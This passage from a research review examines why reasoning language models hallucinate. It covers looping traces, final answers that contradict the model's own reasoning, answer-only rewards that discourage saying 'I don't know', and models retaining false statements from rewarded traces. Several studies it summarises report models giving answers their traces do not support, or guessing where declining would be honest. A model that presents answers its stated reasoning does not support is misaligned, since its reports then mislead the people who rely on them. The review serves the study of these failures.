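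Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that repeating ideas can be an early stage of repeating words. They grouped the sentences of a looping trace by the model's internal activations and found that the trace cycled through the same few groups in varied wording well before the text repeated word for word. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the loop, as the model kept retrying a problem it could not solve. Once the loop started, the next token became almost certain.

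Their test set, LoopBench, has 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Numerical loops, in which digits repeat, are common in all kinds of models. Statement loops, in which sentences repeat, are far more common in reasoning models:

| Model | Statement loops on LoopBench (%) |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1 |
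| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3 |
| Eight open base and chat models | 0 to 2.9 |

Duan and colleagues see no significant link between looping and either distillation or model size, but their own results cast doubt on this. The first four models in the table are the ones DeepSeek fine-tuned on its 800,000 examples, and all four loop far more than any of the other eight open reasoning models they tested, whose highest rate is 13.4%. Larger models also loop less within both Qwen families. Duan and colleagues point to R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is distilled from a later version of R1 and rarely loops. This shows that distillation need not cause loops, so the problem may lie in the earlier training examples or in the models that DeepSeek trained on them.

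Models loop more often on LoopBench than in ordinary use. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, the same four distilled models fell into statement loops 2.5% to 6.3% of the time. The strongest commercial models in the study, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so on only 0.3% of LoopBench with thinking on. In open models, numerical loops persisted even at temperature 1.0, and Duan and colleagues warn that more randomness often makes reasoning less accurate.

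### Why the answer can depart from the trace

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on whether that answer follows from the model's trace. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a telescopic door made of rhombuses. The door is 8.0 units wide and each rhombus has a side of 0.4. The model correctly divides 8.0 by 0.4 to get 20, wrongly halves that to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then states that the answer should be 20. Since 20 is correct, this attempt gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning throughout. Conversely, a sound trace followed by a slip in the answer gets no reward, so training makes that reasoning less likely.

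Jia and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. A language model judged whether each trace led to the answer that followed it. The percentages are averages over five sets of mathematics and exam questions:

| Stage | Correct answers | Correct answers that match the trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.0 | 45.2 | 3.8 |
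| After rewards for the answer alone | 53.8 | 47.1 | 6.7 |
| After rewards for the answer and key steps | 55.3 | 53.2 | 2.0 |

Rewarding the answer alone raised accuracy by 4.7 points, but the trace led to the answer for only 1.8 of those points. Mismatches also became more frequent during this training. For the last row, another language model listed the steps that the model's successful attempts had in common, and the reward also depended on how many of these steps a trace contained. With this reward, most of the mismatches disappeared.

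These are visual problems, and the last column counts mismatches among correct answers, whereas Yao and colleagues looked at wrong ones. But Jia and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, so their result is better evidence that this reward makes answers less consistent with their traces. The effect isn't always visible, since GLM-4-Z1-32B also had reinforcement learning and its mismatch rate on SimpleQA is the same as the distilled model's.

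The same trace can also lead to different answers. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model wrote several answers after each trace during training. In about 25% of cases, a trace that did better than average led to an answer that did worse than average, or the reverse. The tasks were object detection and predicting movement paths, and the figure measures how much answers vary after the same trace, so it is not comparable with Yao and colleagues' 4.6%.

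Mismatches may disrupt training, because they attach the wrong reward to a trace. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) simulates this by flipping rewards at random. Flipping 10% of them slowed learning considerably, and at 20% the standard method made no meaningful progress in 100 steps. Real mismatches are probably less random, so these thresholds may not apply to them.

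A low mismatch rate doesn't show that a model's reasoning determines its answers, because a trace can agree with an answer without having caused it. If the trace about the Red Hot Peppers had argued for Fred Hager, it would have matched the answer, but the model might have named Hager regardless of what the trace said. To find out, a researcher has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

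In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how often traces support their answers on multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and politics. They cut the final answer off each trace and had a language model choose the option that the remaining text supported, or mark it as inconclusive. In English, the trace did not support the answer in 0.91% of Qwen3-32B's replies with thinking on and 2.16% with thinking off. Among wrong answers, the rates were 3.40% and 8.88%.

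With thinking off, the model still had instructions to reason step by step. Mismatch is therefore not confined to reasoning models, as Yao and colleagues claim, and thinking made it rarer in this case. An unsupported answer can also be correct, for example when the model has learned the fact but gives a poor argument for it.

The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison. The judge chose the same option as human readers in only 62.5% of 24 test cases, so its errors could easily be as numerous as the mismatches it counts. Answers can be read from traces more reliably than this. In *VIDEOP2R* (2025), annotators identified the answers in 400 traces about videos with 95% agreement, and Claude 3.7 did so with 96.5% accuracy.

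### Detecting a mismatch

A check that takes less compute is to ask the model for its answer again. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep the finished trace, replace the original answer with the words "The final answer is", and have the model write a new short answer. In their example, the trace correctly solves $3(x-2) = 24$ to get $x = 10$, but the model answers 8, an intermediate value. When asked again, it answers 10, and the mismatch between the two answers reveals the error.

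In their experiments, mainly on mathematics, the two answers agreed for 87.6% of correct replies and 24.7% of incorrect ones. So the answer changed for about three quarters of the incorrect replies, far more than the few per cent of visible mismatches in other studies. Many of these traces probably left the question open enough for a second attempt to produce a different answer, without contradicting the first.

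A disagreement is stronger evidence of an error when the model is wrong more often. If the model gets half the questions wrong, about 86% of the replies that change are errors, compared with only about 40% if it gets a tenth wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore combine the check with other signals, including the model's confidence in each token. The combined method ranks correct replies above incorrect ones slightly better than a vote among eight separate attempts, and takes only 2% longer than writing a single reply. Results outside mathematics were mixed.

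*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested RACE, a related method for factual questions, on seven reasoning models. RACE asks each question several times and adds up four scores, which measure how far the traces agree with one another, how much the answers vary, how well the main trace predicts the answers, and how much of the trace is speculation that the model later drops. On TriviaQA, RACE gave a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

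Agreement between trace and answer contributes little to RACE's performance. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, trace–answer agreement alone scored 67% to 69%, while agreement among traces scored 75% to 80%. Removing the trace–answer score from RACE lowered performance by less than one percentage point. This score misses cases where a model settles on a false name in its trace and repeats it in its answer, because the two are consistent. RACE also cannot catch endless loops like the one about *House of the Dragon*, because the researchers discarded replies in which the model never finished its trace.

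## What controlled experiments show about rewards and about thinking

Most of the wrong answers that Yao and colleagues examined showed neither looping nor a think–answer mismatch, so they must have other causes. Comparing released models is a poor way to find those causes, because two released models seldom differ in only one respect. Other researchers have run more controlled experiments, in which they train the same model in two ways or run it with thinking switched on and off.

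### Rewards and declining to answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" always received 0.

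They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Some were mathematics problems with a condition missing, and others came from SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable questions such as "where are all aliens located?" Before training, the models' average refusal rates were only between 0 and 20%. After training, the models declined fewer than one in ten questions in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. On one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

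In a second version of the training, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them by altering solvable problems, for instance by changing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers". This table compares the two versions:

| Model | SelfAware, declined (%) | MATH-500, correct (%) | AMC 2023, correct (%) |
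|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 94 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 → 99 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 → 70 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 → 35 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |

Three of the models now declined far more often than before any reinforcement learning. The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems, and reached about 90% when they made up 30% of the data. All four models lost some accuracy on AMC 2023, a school competition with only 40 problems. Faulty training data may have contributed to this, because about 13% of the o3-mini problems that Song and colleagues checked did not meet their standard. Some of these could still be solved, so the models were sometimes rewarded for declining a solvable problem.

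This is good evidence that the reward controls how often a model declines. It's less clear that the new reward teaches a model to admit ignorance. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability $u$ that a question has no answer, and its best guess has a probability $c$ of being right. The expected reward is $u$ for declining and $c$ for guessing, so declining is better only if $u > c$. For an obscure question that plainly has an answer, such as the date of a Carrie Underwood award, $u$ is close to 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining.

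Song and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions, so the trained models may also decline questions they could answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would score 100% on SelfAware.

### Rewards and false statements in the trace

A reward for the final answer also reinforces any false statements in the trace before it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured how well models retain such statements. They trained six open models with reinforcement learning on two sets of factual questions, one from TriviaQA and one about a collection of stories and articles called QuALITY. For each question that a model sometimes got right, they took one successful attempt and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in its trace. False statements appeared in 27% to 55% of the sentences, depending on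 the model and the question set.

They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options, and put it to versions of the model saved at different points in training. Let $a(M_j, h)$ be 1 if version $M_j$ picks falsehood $h$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p(h)$ be the last version saved before the model trained on the trace containing it. The memorization score is the average after that point minus the value just before it:

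$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p(h)}\sum_{j=p(h)+1}^{T} a(M_j,h) \;-\; a(M_{p(h)},h)$$

Eight saved versions followed the starting one, so $T = 8$. If version 3 rejects a falsehood and four of the five later versions pick it, the score is $4/5 - 0 = 0.8$. A falsehood that the model picked all along scores 0.

The average score was 4.83 percentage points, meaning the later versions picked about one extra falsehood in every 20. The average was 0.17 points for falsehoods in traces about questions the model never trained on. The effect appeared in all six models on both sets and did not weaken during a second pass through the training questions.

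Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to the scores. If a trace contains a claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona and then a correction, the whole text still gets the reward. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. This complicates remedies such as Li and Ng's, which check each sentence of the trace. Penalising retracted falsehoods might also make a model less likely to propose an idea and then reject it, which is useful in mathematics.

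Falsehoods from hard questions stuck most firmly. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because the advantage compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In a group of 16, a success has an advantage of about +1.7 if there are four successes, but +3.9 if it is the only one. Training therefore reinforces everything in a successful trace most strongly on the hardest questions, even when the success was a lucky guess.

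The multiple-choice probe has limits. As Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge, a model that picks a falsehood from a list wouldn't necessarily write it unprompted. The true answer also seems to be missing from the options, because a variant that adds "None of the above" counts it as correct. The main score therefore shows that a model picks its own falsehood over other falsehoods, which is a weaker result than picking it over the truth. In the more informative variant, the model chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often after it trained on the trace. The probability that the model would generate the false statement in reply to the question also rose sharply at that point, and this measure doesn't depend on multiple choice.

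The comparison also leaves the role of the reward somewhat uncertain, because the unrewarded falsehoods come from different questions, on which the model did not train. Falsehoods from failed attempts at the same questions would be a better control. Training a model to imitate text that contains false statements would probably make it repeat them too, so the problem may not be specific to reinforcement learning.

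Accuracy on new questions improved during this training by 3.2% on average for TriviaQA and 8.9% for QuALITY. A model can evidently pick up false beliefs while getting more answers right. This result provides little evidence about training on mathematics, because a trace about algebra contains few claims about geography or history.

### Thinking on and off in the same model

Some models can answer with or without a trace, so researchers can test the effect of thinking without changing the weights. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, and sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

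Their main measure is pass@k, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, in some cases nearly doubling it. They conclude that thinking gives a model access to facts it could hardly reach otherwise.

For large $k$, however, pass@k can be high even when a model is rarely right. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 100 attempts with probability $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. Many of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and a model that picks at random from 50 plausible years has the same 2% chance. The gains in single-attempt accuracy are smaller but easier to interpret.

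Gekhman and colleagues then asked why thinking helps with questions that need no working out. They replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer after this filler. Its accuracy on a single attempt still rose:

| Condition | SimpleQA Verified (% correct) | EntityQuestions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
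| Filler in place of the trace | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The filler contains no facts, so the model must benefit from the extra computation it does while processing more text, or simply from being in thinking mode. To tell these apart, Gekhman and colleagues also tried a single "Let me think." The longer filler did better, so length matters, but on SimpleQA Verified, performance improved only up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

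They propose a second mechanism, factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. To test it, they extracted the facts from each trace, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining list to the model with thinking off. With no list, the model had named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length.

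On both question sets, the lists worked considerably better than filler of equal length. On a single attempt, however, filler alone achieves about three quarters of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA Verified and nearly seven eighths on EntityQuestions, so the content of the trace can add little. Gekhman and colleagues credit priming with most of the benefit of thinking, which may be right for pass@k but does not fit these single-attempt results.

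Priming could also do harm, because the recalled facts may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each trace with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Part of this gap must come from differences between questions, since a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without them, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They take a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts make a correct answer less likely.

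This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the rates come from as few as ten traces, which gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points for a question the model gets right half the time. This noise flattens a fitted line, so the slope could fall below 1 even if false facts had no effect. Establishing the effect would require inserting a false fact into a trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

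In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied recall by first testing whether a model has stored a fact. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. A fact counts as stored if the model, with thinking off, can usually supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. It counts as known if the model usually gets each of four questions right, two asking for the club and two asking for the band.

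The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% with thinking off and 11% to 12% with it on. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones.

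Facts that a model can complete in context may also be easier to guess, which would explain some of the difference between stored and unstored facts. But Calderon and colleagues also found that models trained to reason gave the right answer in a larger share of attempts at the same question when thinking was on. More varied guessing is hard to square with that result, which suggests that at least some of the pass@k gains reflect real recall.

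Neither study shows whether thinking makes a model more willing to guess. Gekhman and colleagues report correct answers but don't separate the other responses into false answers and refusals, while Calderon and colleagues leave unattempted questions out of their scores.

### Newer models and invented terms

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested thinking in more recent models, but on information in the prompt rather than facts from training. The model reads a description of a grid of rooms, a chess position or a long log of computer commands, and then answers questions about it. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. These are the error rates with thinking off and at a medium setting:

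| Task | GPT-5.5, off → on (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grids of rooms | 4.8 → 5.0 | 7.2 → 7.7 |
| Chess | 48.3 → 0.3 | 39.7 → 19.8 |
| Command logs | 13.6 → 5.9 | 20.8 → 17.8 |

On the grids, more thinking did not help GPT-5.5 and made Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse. Most of Sonnet's extra errors were on questions about cause and effect, where its error rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps. In chess, thinking eliminated nearly all of GPT-5.5's errors, as expected, since many of the questions require working through moves. Whether thinking reduces "hallucination" in this sense depends on how much calculation the task needs.

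Some questions about the command logs can't be answered from the log, and the correct response is to say so. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these right with thinking off, 76.9% with thinking set to medium and 84.3% with it set to high. There were only about 100 such questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked models about things that do not exist. They made more than 60,000 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of text. They counted any reply that did not decline as a hallucination. They conclude that reasoning models invent more than other models, but they compared different model families. Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary chat model, did worse on every type of question than both reasoning models they tested.

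Their comparison within one model suggests the opposite. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B explained the meaning of invented terms 54.8% of the time at low reasoning effort and 41.0% at medium effort. When asked where they were discovered or took place, it treated them as real 72.7% of the time at low effort and 43.9% at medium effort. These figures exclude runs that hit the length limit, which became more common at medium effort. If the model would have made something up in most of the excluded runs, the improvement is smaller than it appears.

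Developers' own reports on recent models suggest that the trade-off between answering and declining persists. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. Because this comparison is between two model versions, it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, so the HalluWorld figures may not hold for newer Claude models.

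OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* describes running safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use and capability tests at the highest. This suits the company's purposes, since most people use the low settings, but it doesn't show how results on the same test change with the amount of thinking.

### Which disagreements remain

Some of the disagreement about reasoning models comes from counting different things. For example, DeepSeek counted R1's correct answers, while OpenAI counted o3's false ones. Similarly, the views that thinking helps recall and that rewards encourage guessing can both be true, because the recall experiments measure correct answers and Song and colleagues count failures to decline.

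The effect of thinking also depends on the type of question. Thinking can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but a model has no stored facts to recall about an invented term. SimpleQA mixes the two situations because every question has an answer, but a small model has stored few of those answers. For most of the questions, the best it could do is decline to answer.

Training and thinking are also separate causes, and most comparisons of released models combine them. For example, when Yao and colleagues compared MiMo-7B-RL-Zero with its base model, they measured the combined effect of new weights and a long trace. Training could make a model worse at answering directly while thinking made up for some of the loss. Testing this would require running the trained model without a trace as well.

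None of this resolves the conflict over R1 and V3. Yao and colleagues found R1 ahead and Li and Ng found it behind, although both studies scored the share of good answers and neither separated the effects of training from those of thinking. The difference between recalling facts and resisting popular misconceptions may explain part of the conflict, but not why R1 did little better than chance on HaluEval. R1 may be worse at choosing between two answers, or many of its replies may have been unfinished or in the wrong format. Counting wrong, declined and unusable replies separately would help to settle it.

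The effect of reinforcement learning without imitation is also unresolved. DeepMath-Zero got worse and Li and Ng's model got better, but the two had different training data and rewards, and were not evaluated on any of the same factual tests.
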